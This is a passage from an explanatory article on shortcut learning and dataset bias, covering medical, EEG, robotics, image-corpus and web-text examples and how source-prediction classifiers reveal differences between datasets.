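Even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may be too high, because a test on data from a new source detects a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.949. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, for instance, a network could use a patient's sex to score above chance in both without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

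Joseph Janizek, a co-author of the study, describes this kind of dataset as "worst-case confounding" (University of Washington Allen School, 2021). When all the positives come from one archive and all the negatives from another, the data contain no infected patients from the second archive and no healthy ones from the first. A training method that removed every cue a network could use to recognise the archive would also remove every cue to the disease.

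### Coughs from two testing programmes

Researchers also hoped that a phone could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers with evidence for the idea, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then tested the idea on a much larger dataset, collected as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. The recordings came from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Participants coughed, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud.

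Instead of organising its own tests, the study invited people from two existing programmes. NHS Test and Trace mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, and at first the study contacted them only after a positive result. REACT tested random samples of the population to estimate how common the virus was. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, break down the 37,018 complete submissions from the first nine months:

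| Programme | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT | 164 | 22,857 |

Someone who knew only which programme a person came from could correctly guess 97% of the test results. The odds of a positive result were about 1,900 times as high in Test and Trace as in REACT. By comparison, the odds of a pneumonia label differed by a factor of about 43 between the two hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study.

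Everyone made their recordings on their own phone or computer through the same web page, so, unlike with the X-rays, the equipment did not differ between groups. The groups differed in who took part, with about 97% of the people who tested positive reporting symptoms, compared with 23% of those who tested negative. Labelling everyone with symptoms as infected would give an AUC of 0.87 without any audio.

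A cough comes from the person and not the collection pipeline, because an ill person would cough into any microphone. But the way participants were recruited exaggerated the link between coughing and the virus. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between symptoms and infection at 0.66 among people enrolled because of their symptoms. In a random sample from a population where 2% are infected, it would be 0.15.

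With a random split into training and test participants, their best audio model scored 0.846. They then made a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each among people who shared the same recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and answers about six symptoms. None of those characteristics could help a model tell the two apart. On this test set, the score fell to 0.619, with a confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.644.

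The model might have done badly because its unmatched training data did not require it to learn subtler signs. The researchers checked this by training on a matched set of 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people. The score rose only to 0.635, and on matched participants who joined the study later it fell slightly, from 0.621 to 0.604.

Pigoli and colleagues compared a simpler audio model with a model that used only participants' details, such as symptoms and age. They also deliberately included many unusual cases in one test set, such as older people who tested positive and people from Test and Trace who tested negative.

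| Test set | Audio | Participants' details |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Many unusual cases | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The audio model never scored much higher than predictions based on the participants' details. The two scores were almost the same even on the matched test set, where most of those details had lost their predictive value.

Matching on symptoms is a severe test, because COVID-19 causes coughing and a model that detects coughs is therefore detecting an effect of the disease. Coppock and colleagues reply that it is easier to ask people whether they have a cough. They simulated a general population in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. In that population, a model based on symptoms and demographic details scored 0.757, the audio model scored 0.733, and a model that combined them scored 0.787, so the recordings added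 some information. But when the researchers weighed the harm of missed infections against that of needless isolation, neither the combined model nor the model without audio was better in every situation.

It is also unclear whether the remaining 0.619 reflects a real acoustic effect of the virus, symptoms that people did not report, or differences in where they recorded. Coppock and colleagues' exploratory tests suggest that unmeasured differences explain part of it, but they call the results inconclusive.

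Pigoli and colleagues attribute some of the imbalance to the small number of participants who had symptoms but tested negative, and recommend watching for such gaps during recruitment. Researchers can match participants afterwards only if they recorded the relevant details, and matching discards most of the data. The team had paid to collect recordings from tens of thousands of people, but its strictest test could include only 1,814 of them.

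### EEG recordings with one class at a time

The order in which a team collects data can also create a shortcut, even if every recording comes from the same person in the same room. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG recordings which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They reported an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

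Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 for each kind of object. The 50 pictures of one kind appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by a blank screen for ten seconds. Grouping the pictures this way is convenient, and repeating similar stimuli also tends to produce a clearer signal in a short recording.

However, EEG signals also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the skin's electrical properties. If a classifier can use the drift to tell roughly when a recording was made, it can infer which block was on the screen and hence the kind of object. The researchers made this easier by using about 80% of the images for training and taking the test images from the same blocks. If they chose the images at random, a test image in the middle of a block had a 97% chance of appearing directly before or after a training image.

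Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, repeated the experiment with the pictures in blocks and then in random order. With random order, every classifier they tried performed at chance. They then replaced the true labels on the random-order recordings with labels based only on when each picture had appeared. Accuracy rose far above chance, to the level they had obtained on the original data, although each label now covered pictures of many different objects.

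They also reanalysed the original recordings. Filtering out slow changes reduced accuracy from about 93% to about 32%. When they tested on blocks left out of the training data, accuracy fell to chance. This second test would have been difficult even without drift, because each person had seen each kind of object in only one block. The training examples for the kind of object being tested therefore had to come from other people, whose brains and electrode positions differed.

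The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accept that slow drift inflated the original result, and report about 50% accuracy after proper filtering. But they argue that the remaining accuracy comes mostly from real responses to the pictures. They tested this by checking whether classifiers could match the blank-screen periods to the neighbouring blocks. If drift identified the block, it should also identify it during the blank screen, but accuracy was only slightly above chance. This is a useful check, though a blank screen may also change the signal in ways that confuse a classifier trained on responses to pictures.

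Palazzo and colleagues also ran their own experiment with pictures in random order. Both teams' main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Test | Li and colleagues | Palazzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings after filtering | about 32% | about 50% |
| Random order, true labels | chance | chance |
| Random order, labels based on time | far above chance | slightly above chance |

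They blame the difference in the last row on how Li and colleagues ran their sessions. The original participants rested after about four minutes, whereas Li and colleagues' sessions lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks. Tired participants may pay less attention, which weakens the response to the pictures and leaves more of the drift. Li and colleagues also analysed each person separately, while the original team pooled data from all six.

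In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) then tested whether more data would help. One man looked at 40,000 pictures in random order, 1,000 for each of 40 kinds of object. The best of eight classifiers was right 7.0% of the time, clearly better than the 2.5% expected by chance but far below 50%. The original team's two networks performed at chance.

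The man's average brain response showed a clear reaction to the pictures in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking at them. But each run lasted 20 minutes and he usually took a break only after about three runs, so the objection about attention still partly applies. The study also tested only one person and only the classification methods that were standard in 2021.

Both teams therefore agree that drift inflated the 82.9%. Neither team could identify the objects when people saw pictures in random order, using about as many pictures as the original experiment or fewer. They still disagree about how much of the remaining 50% comes from drift, and whether blocks are acceptable if sessions are short and the data are filtered. An experiment could help settle this by showing each kind of object in several short blocks, in a different order each day, and testing on days left out of training.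 Li and colleagues did something similar and found chance accuracy when the order changed, but they used the long sessions that the original team criticised.

Shuffling the pictures adds no recording time, but a classifier that can no longer rely on when each picture was shown needs more pictures. The original experiment took about 23 minutes per person. Ahmed and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study that their ten sessions took more than sixty hours, including preparation and breaks. They estimated that showing one person the 1.4 million images of a standard ImageNet collection would take more than a year of working days.

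### Robot demonstrations from separate laboratories

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Physical AI* that real attempts at a robot task also take time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise the robot or reset the scene. A laboratory can save effort by leaving its cameras and furniture in place while operators repeat a short list of tasks. Developers then combine such datasets from many laboratories to train a generalist policy, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements for many tasks.

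Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of this kind, with more than a million episodes in total. Scenes within each dataset varied far less than in common image datasets, and the datasets barely overlapped visually. In a simulator, the researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead, as in a task from a different dataset.

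To explain this, they divide what a robot observes into factors that matter for the task, *u*, such as the instruction, and factors that do not, *v*, such as the camera angle. Within each dataset, they assume, the two are independent. But if two equally large datasets share no tasks and no camera angles, combining them makes *u* and *v* related. The strength of the relationship, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

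*Ī* = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety within the datasets. It adds up the entropy of *u* and of *v* in both datasets, in bits. If each laboratory has one task and one camera angle, *C* is 0 and *Ī* is 1, so the angle reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits. *C* is then 8 and *Ī* falls to 0.33.

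More variety within each laboratory makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it. In the second case, the camera angle still shows which laboratory a recording came from, which rules out four of the eight tasks. Overlap between the laboratories directly weakens the connection between camera angle and task. If both laboratories recorded all the tasks from all the angles equally often, *Ī* would be 0.

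Xing and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another. When they asked for the second object while filming from the first angle, the robot often went for the first object. Its success rate on these swapped combinations was 0.2. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles, the success rate rose to 0.75 and they saw no further shortcut behaviour.

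A third object helps with the other two because it makes the robot use the instruction to choose between objects. Suppose each laboratory now divides its recordings equally between its own object and the shared one. From the first angle, the robot sometimes has to fetch the first object and sometimes the third. Calculating *Ī* directly for this case gives 0.4, down from 1. Seeing the same object from both angles probably also helped the policy.

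The researchers varied the camera angles and object positions more systematically in a simulator. More variety within the datasets and smaller differences between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut, but more varied object positions did not help a policy that received no written instructions.

Variety can also make the problem worse. In one test, the number of camera angles rose from two to ten, but each task had its own angle. The success rate on new combinations dropped to zero because each angle now identified a single task. A laboratory that moves its camera every time it starts a new task could create this problem while trying to make its data more varied.

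These experiments show that the mechanism works in small, controlled datasets, including one with a real robot. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't identify which shortcuts policies learn from Open X-Embodiment as a whole. They also measured variety mostly from how scenes looked, and could not measure how much object positions or grasps varied.

### A fleet of identical robots

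Newer projects avoid some of these differences by using one organisation and one type of robot. In *AIRoA MoMa*, Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 80,000 hours with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. Trained operators controlled the robots remotely from dedicated centres, so the project could recruit operators regardless of where the robots were. A central system assigned the tasks, and dashboards tracked the operators' performance.

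Of 1,432 task labels, 205 cover 92% of the recorded time, averaging about 360 hours each, compared with about five hours for each of the others. Some labels are different names for similar tasks, so these figures may somewhat misstate how concentrated the recordings are. Repeating tasks is useful because operators get faster and a policy may need many examples of a difficult movement.

Concentration on common tasks can create a shortcut only if sites record those tasks in different proportions. If one site did nearly all of the shelf stocking and another nearly all of the kitchen work, for example, a model could use the site to predict the task. Takanami and colleagues label each recording with its site and robot, so users can check for this imbalance or keep a site out of training.

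Another possible trace of the pipeline in the released dataset is that its 5,025 hours include only successful steps that passed the project's quality checks. People and robots both drop bottles, but a policy trained on this data will get few examples of what to do next. Takanami and colleagues trained policies on a larger internal set that also consisted almost entirely of successes, and those policies completed 60 of 70 steps on a real robot. Each trial began from the step's intended starting position, so the result is weak evidence about recovering from mistakes.

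### What scale can and cannot fix

Keeping examples cheap lets a team with a fixed budget buy many more of them, and large datasets have driven much of the progress in machine learning. This argument for cheap collection is strongest where useful data would otherwise be too expensive to collect at all.

Videos of people doing everyday tasks may be such a case. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) introduces a collection of one million hours of first-person and third-person video. Deng and Zhou gathered the videos by searching and crawling online platforms, reusing open datasets and making some recordings of their own. Much of this footage already existed, so nobody had to operate a robot to produce it.

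One experiment prepared models for robot control with either 1,000 hours of first-person human video from HumanNet or 100 hours of recordings from real robots. After the same further training, the model prepared with human video had equal or slightly lower error on recorded validation data. If an hour of human video costs less than a tenth as much as an hour of robot data, human video therefore gives at least as low an error for less money. However, a model with lower error does not necessarily complete more tasks on a robot.

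More data reduces the effect of random errors, adds examples of rare situations and makes weak signals easier to detect, even when the recordings are cheap. Ahmed and colleagues needed at least half of their 40,000 recordings to reach the small but real accuracy they found.

As with the ventilation hum, though, collecting more data the same way doesn't remove the link between source and answer. The 112,120 negative X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset came from the NIH, but they could not show what COVID-19 looked like there. The British audio study was larger than any earlier one of its kind with confirmed test results, but random splits still gave a misleading score.

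Adding more sources can even strengthen the connection. Xing and colleagues' formula is for two datasets, but the same calculation works for *m* equally large ones that share no tasks or camera angles:

*Ī* = 2 log₂ *m* / (2 log₂ *m* + *h*)

The average variety within a dataset, *h*, is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v*. With four tasks and four angles in each dataset, *h* is 4 bits. Two datasets give an *Ī* of 0.33 and 27 give 0.70, because the camera angle identifies the laboratory, which rules out far more tasks when there are 27 laboratories than when there are two. The datasets in Open X-Embodiment are less neatly separated, but the example explains why Xing and colleagues warn that adding similarly fragmented data can harm a policy.

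They point out that the developers of two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the collection and used more controlled data. This fits their explanation, though those policies differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

Large collections of human video may have an advantage because many unrelated people film the same activity in different homes and with different cameras. The robot laboratories lacked this kind of overlap, but it isn't guaranteed in human video either. HumanNet gathered much of its material through keyword searches and whole video channels, then removed clips with heavy blur, blocked views or a static picture. If most videos of an activity came from a few channels, each with its own fixed kitchen and camera position, a model could learn to recognise the channel. Counting how many channels show each activity would reveal this problem, which can't be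 seen from the number of hours.

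## What it shows when a model can tell which dataset an example came from

Counting channels only works for sources that someone has recorded. A more general check is source prediction, which trains a classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same world, the classifier could only guess, so researchers often treat a high score as evidence that at least one of them is skewed.

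For two datasets of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

*A* = (1 + *d*) / 2

where *d* is the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the two datasets in how common any one group of examples is. Suppose that 70% of the recordings in one speech collection have background noise and 30% in another, and that they don't differ in any other way. Then *d* is 0.4, and the best classifier names the right collection 70% of the time. The formula would give the same result if the collections differed in accent instead of noise, so a high score doesn't show what kind of difference the classifier found.

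### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros introduced this check in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), using 12 photo datasets for object recognition. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each identified the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they cropped images from five of the datasets to show only the cars, a classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For example, one dataset had many side views and another had many racing cars. Classifiers trained to recognise cars also did much worse on other datasets. Their average precision, which measures how well they ranked images with cars above the rest, fell from 53.4% on their own dataset to 27.5% on the others.

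Later collections were far larger and more varied. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the check with three of them: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr; CC, from the wider web; and DataComp, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%.

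As a control, Liu and He split images from YFCC at random into three artificial datasets. Networks could memorise small training sets perfectly but scored 33% on new images, so the 84.7% must come from real differences between the collections. To test whether the network relied on technical marks such as those left by compression, they added noise, blurred the images or changed their colours. The score fell only moderately, so they concluded that the network had learned more than such marks.

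### Image size as a giveaway

A tiny network easily beats twenty experts at telling the collections apart, which would be odd if the collections differed mainly in what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the networks mostly recognise an image's original size. Many DataComp images are about 100 pixels across, while images of about 640 pixels are more common in CC. Software resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before it reaches the network, but enlarging a small image leaves different marks from shrinking a large one.

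Three networks trained on 10,000 images per dataset were tested on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, and 510 of 1,000 measuring 640 by 640 to CC. The other two networks gave similar results. Image size can therefore affect a network's answer when the image contains no other clues, but photographs usually contain some.

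Saleknia and Sabokrou ran two further experiments on the real photographs. In one, they resized every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, which partly hides the original marks. One network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%. In the other, they resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. A network trained only on this difference scored 88.5%, higher than when it was trained on the photographs.

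The resizing result leaves much of the network's accuracy unexplained, since at 70.9% the network kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The drop may also be partly due to lost content, because the smaller images have only a quarter as many pixels. But the extra step did not remove all the marks of the original size, so the remaining 70.9% doesn't come from content alone. Liu and He had reduced images even further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still reached 78.4%, but with a hundred times as many training images.

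The residue also contains some of the photograph's content, because subtracting a slightly blurred copy leaves mostly edges, which can show the outlines of objects. The subtraction may also make the original size easier to detect than in an ordinary photograph, because an image smaller than 224 pixels loses little when software enlarges it and shrinks it back, and so leaves almost no residue. The 88.5% therefore shows that the residue contains plenty of information about the source, but not how much of that information a network uses when given the whole picture.

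Even so, the size effect weakens the common precaution of preprocessing all images identically, because the same resizing can leave different marks on images that started at different sizes. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) takes this precaution with X-rays from three breast-screening datasets to try to rule out differences in preparation as an explanation for its results.

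### Sorting images without dataset names

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a test that doesn't train a classifier on dataset names. They used DINOv2, an image foundation model trained to represent differently cropped and coloured versions of a picture alike, and sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of their representations. They then matched each group to a dataset in the way that got the most images right, but only 47.0% of images were in the group matched to their own dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou consider this near chance (33%) and conclude that the collections differ much less in content than one would infer from the classifiers' accuracy.

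The same method recovers obvious categories with 82% accuracy on a standard set of ten kinds of object. But it finds the largest differences between images, which may not be the differences between datasets. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of portraits and landscapes, but nine in ten pictures in one come from Europe and nine in ten in the other come from Asia. If the method sorted the pictures into two groups, it would probably separate portraits from landscapes, and those groups would match the collections only 50% of the time. A classifier that recognised the region could identify the right collection 90% of the time.

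A probe trained on the same DINOv2 representations identified the correct dataset for 66.9% of images. Some of that accuracy may reflect image size, because the representations still contain cues about size. Image encoders can also retain traces of the camera, and pathology models can retain traces of the hospital. When Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that fills in detail, a probe could tell the enlarged images from the originals 76.6% of the time, while sorting the images into groups scored 50.0%, which is chance.

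They count this as a success because the enlarged pictures showed the same things. But it also means sorting can miss information plainly in the representation, and it could miss a difference in content too.

### What the pictures show

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested content more directly in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They reduced the images from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time, then trained a new classifier on each version.

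| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map labelling each area as sky, wall and so on | 69.8% |
| Caption of one paragraph | 66.1% |
| Caption of one sentence | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New image generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content. A caption contains no pixels, so image size could influence it only indirectly, for instance if the captioning model described small images more vaguely. With paragraph captions, the classifier kept about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The generated images are a stricter check because one model generated them all, which removes most differences in size and compression. The classifier still scored 58.1% on them,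 far above the 33% expected from guessing.

These results show that the collections differ noticeably in ways other than image size. They don't show that content matters more than size, because the two can provide overlapping evidence. If small images are often product photographs, for example, a network could identify the dataset from either the size or the content. Subtracting one score from another therefore can't show how much of the 82% comes from each.

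The experts may also have done poorly because people who browse a few hundred examples would struggle to learn how common each object is in each collection. A simple classifier learned those frequencies from many images and got about 52% right, knowing only which objects were in each picture.

Zeng and colleagues suggest how the collection process produced the differences in content. Flickr users upload many outdoor scenes and pictures of people, so YFCC contains many of them. DataComp's creators kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which may be why DataComp has fewer objects per picture and many products on plain backgrounds. In survey research terms, resizing marks concern measurement, while the choice of pictures concerns representation. Both come from the pipeline, but removing every technical mark would still leave collections that differ in what they show.

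### Text from a single web archive

Text allows a cleaner comparison because many of the large datasets used to train language models come from the same source, Common Crawl. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared seven of them. All seven were built by extracting text from web pages, filtering it and removing duplicates, but with different tools and rules. A small language model trained to tell three of the datasets apart (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb) was right for 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

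The corpora don't all contain the same pages. For example, C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and DolmaCC from crawls between 2020 and 2023. But these two were the hardest to tell apart, so crawl date probably explains little of the difference between the corpora.

How the creators extracted the text may matter more. C4 and DolmaCC use text that Common Crawl had already extracted, while FineWeb and RefinedWeb use text extracted with a program called trafilatura. The classifier was right only 75.5% of the time when telling FineWeb from RefinedWeb, but at least 87% of the time when telling C4 from either of them. However, RedPajama-V2 also appears to use Common Crawl's own text and is still easy to tell from C4, so filtering must matter too.

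In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of extraction by running three extraction programs on the same web pages and applying the same filters to the results. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, 61% passed with only one. The choice of program therefore changed which pages, and which people's writing, ended up in the corpus. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard language tests, but not on questions about tables. After training on pages with tables, a model answered 11.9% of the questions correctly when the best program had extracted the pages, and 1.6% when the program was one that usually deletes tables.

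### What gives a text away

Mansour and Heckel also altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and retrained their classifier on each version. In this experiment, it scored 87.4% on the originals.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence by a language model | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
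| Rewritten freely, without unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |
| Only the number of times each word appears | 63.5% |

Formatting seems to matter more than exact wording, since removing the formatting lowered the score by fifteen points and rewriting every sentence lowered it by only about four. But the score was still well above 50% after free rewriting without unnecessary formatting. The remaining clues may include subject matter and length. In that version, the texts from C4 averaged 371 tokens (word pieces) and those from FineWeb averaged 489.

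Formatting alone is sometimes enough to identify a corpus. The program that produced DCLM-Baseline often puts blank lines between sentences, and the classifier distinguished this corpus from any of the others at least 97% of the time. A reader might hardly notice the blank lines, and they carry no information about the people who wrote the pages.

### The cost of training on one corpus

To test whether these differences affect language models, Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each corpus and measured its perplexity on all seven. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A value of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

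The table shows how much worse a model trained on C4 did on each of the other corpora than one trained on that corpus. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the reported perplexities.

| Test corpus | Accuracy of telling it from C4 | Perplexity, trained on the test corpus | Perplexity, trained on C4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolmaCC | 69.4% | 31.9 | 33.0 | 3% |
| FineWeb | 87.4% | 34.4 | 39.2 | 14% |
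| RefinedWeb | 90.7% | 35.1 | 46.1 | 31% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 92.9% | 23.7 | 31.4 | 32% |
| RedPajama-V2 | 95.6% | 26.7 | 34.8 | 30% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 98.9% | 32.3 | 54.8 | 70% |

The easier a corpus is to tell from C4, the worse the C4 model generally does on it. This relation is looser for models trained on other corpora. For example, the classifier separates FineWeb from C4 more easily than from FineWeb-Edu, but a model trained on FineWeb does relatively worse on FineWeb-Edu than on C4. Trivial differences between corpora can also raise perplexity, just as they can make source prediction easier. A model trained on text that rarely has blank lines between sentences will predict those blank lines badly, even if it predicts the sentences themselves well.

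A model trained on equal parts of all seven corpora, with the same total amount of text, came second on each corpus, behind only the model trained on that corpus alone. This is not surprising, because it had seen some text from every corpus. More usefully, it also did best on two outside collections. Its perplexity was 42.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 44.6 for the best single-corpus model, and 41.2 on a broad benchmark that includes social media and computer code, compared with 42.2. These gains are small, and the experiment used small models with one training run each.

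Liu and He found a similar benefit for images, where a model trained on an equal mixture of six datasets had the lowest average error across them.

### Fingerprints in generated text

Text generated by a language model can carry recognisable features of the model's training corpus, which Mansour and Heckel call fingerprints. They generated texts from a single starting token with three publicly available language models, each trained on a different corpus. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right one for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of original texts.

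Further training weakened the fingerprint but didn't remove it. In a comparison of two of the corpora, the classifier scored 97.4% on text generated by the original models and 89.1% on text from versions trained further to follow instructions.

A model's output can also reveal which model wrote it for reasons unrelated to its training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models of different sizes on identical data. A classifier identified which model wrote a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With three models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds, the accuracy was 46.1%.

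These quirks are unlikely to explain Mansour and Heckel's result, because their classifier was not trained on text from the models. In a similar experiment with images, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three photo collections, and their classifier identified the collection behind 77.6% of the generated pictures. But that classifier was trained on generated pictures, so it may have learned quirks of the generators as well as features of the collections.

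### What a score can establish

A high score on new examples proves that the datasets differ, and for two datasets it also gives a minimum for how much they differ. The classifier's 88% score on C4 and FineWeb means that the share of texts it assigns to FineWeb is 76 percentage points higher in FineWeb than in C4. Finding out what those texts have in common requires experiments like those with captions and rewritten texts.

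A low score proves much less, because another classifier might do better. On one set of prompts, Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not distinguish answers by the chatbots GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but a larger one was right about 70% of the time. Source prediction can also miss an important omission. Suppose two speech collections are alike except that people who stutter make up 1% of one and are missing from the other. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time.

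Source prediction also cannot detect a bias that all the datasets share. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched. Every corpus made from the archive lacks that page, so comparing those corpora would never reveal the gap. Torralba and Efros (2011) noted that measuring a dataset's bias properly would mean comparing the dataset with the visual world, but that comparison would need another dataset, which could also be biased.

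A high score also doesn't show that a model trained for another task will use the differences between datasets as a shortcut. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classifier told four public X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly. Telling them apart would help a network detect pneumonia only if the disease were more common in some of them than in others. In Zech and colleagues' controlled experiment, equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals removed that advantage.

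A classifier can identify the source from signs of the illness. In the depression app, the recording site matched the diagnosis 90% of the time and intonation matched it 80% of the time, so a classifier that used only intonation would name the right site 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The team could avoid this by having the classifier predict the site using only the controls' recordings. If it still succeeded, it would have found a difference between the sites' rooms or between their healthy volunteers.

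## Traces of cameras and hospitals in general-purpose image models

Researchers can also apply source prediction to a finished model by testing whether a probe can identify an image's camera or hospital from the model's representation. Many teams build on the same few foundation models, so a trace in one can affect many products.

Research on such traces makes three claims that are easy to confuse:

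- The trace is readable, meaning that such a probe succeeds.
- The trace organises the representation, so that images from the same camera or hospital lie close together even when they show different things.
- The trace changes predictions, so that the answer about what an image shows depends on where it came from.

Suppose a model represents each tissue image by two numbers. The first is 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. The second is 0 for hospital A and *h* for hospital B. A probe can identify the hospital perfectly whether *h* is 0.1 or 3. But when *h* is 0.1, a tumour from A is 0.1 away from a tumour from B and 1 away from healthy tissue from A, so the images group by tissue type. When *h* is 3, those distances are 3 and 1, so the images group by hospital.

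A classifier trained on both kinds of tissue from both hospitals can ignore the second number, whether *h* is 3 or 0.1. But suppose all the training tumours came from B and all the healthy tissue from A, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearer group. It will then classify a tumour from A as healthy if *h* = 3, but correctly as a tumour if *h* = 0.1.

### What a photograph reveals about its camera

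In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, which are models that turn an image into a representation. Some had learned from ImageNet's labels, some had learned from images alone (self-supervised training), and the rest were image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions.

To test whether models retain traces of image processing, the researchers gave each training photograph a random setting for compression, sharpening, resizing or the resizing method. They then trained linear probes to identify the setting from each model's representation of the photograph. Because the settings were random, the probes could not infer them from what the photograph showed. On ImageNet photographs, probes on some image-text models identified compression, sharpening and resizing settings with over 80% accuracy,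 compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. The resizing method was the hardest to identify, although accuracy for the best models was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised models.

Camera settings are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, split them so that no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets, and masked the central 95% of every image. With that much hidden, the encoders could no longer recognise the subjects of ImageNet photographs. Yet for every image-text model, a probe correctly identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time, and for some models more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. A small part of a picture can therefore reveal the camera's manufacturer,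 but far from reliably. Accuracy was higher without the mask, probably because the subject of a photograph also gives clues about the camera.

### When the wrong pictures match

The camera also affects which photographs lie close together. In CLIP's representation, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or other digital camera). The figure was 54% for DINOv2, a self-supervised model. If both types were equally common, a representation unrelated to camera type would give about 50%. But these photographs were not masked, so some of the grouping may come from what people photograph with their phones.

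To test how processing affects predictions, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the classes of its nearest training images, using five set-ups that differed in which training images had the same processing as the test image. A simplified example shows why the set-ups can give different results. Suppose the nearest training image of the correct class is 0.30 away, the nearest of a wrong class is 0.35 away, and a difference in compression adds 0.10. If only the correct-class image is compressed differently from the test image, its distance rises to 0.40, and the wrong-class image becomes the nearest.

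| Training images processed like the test image | Distance to correct class | Distance to wrong class | Nearest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.35 | correct |
| None | 0.40 | 0.45 | correct |
| Only the correct class | 0.30 | 0.45 | correct |
| Only the wrong classes | 0.40 | 0.35 | wrong |
| A random selection | 0.30 or 0.40 | 0.35 or 0.45 | usually correct |

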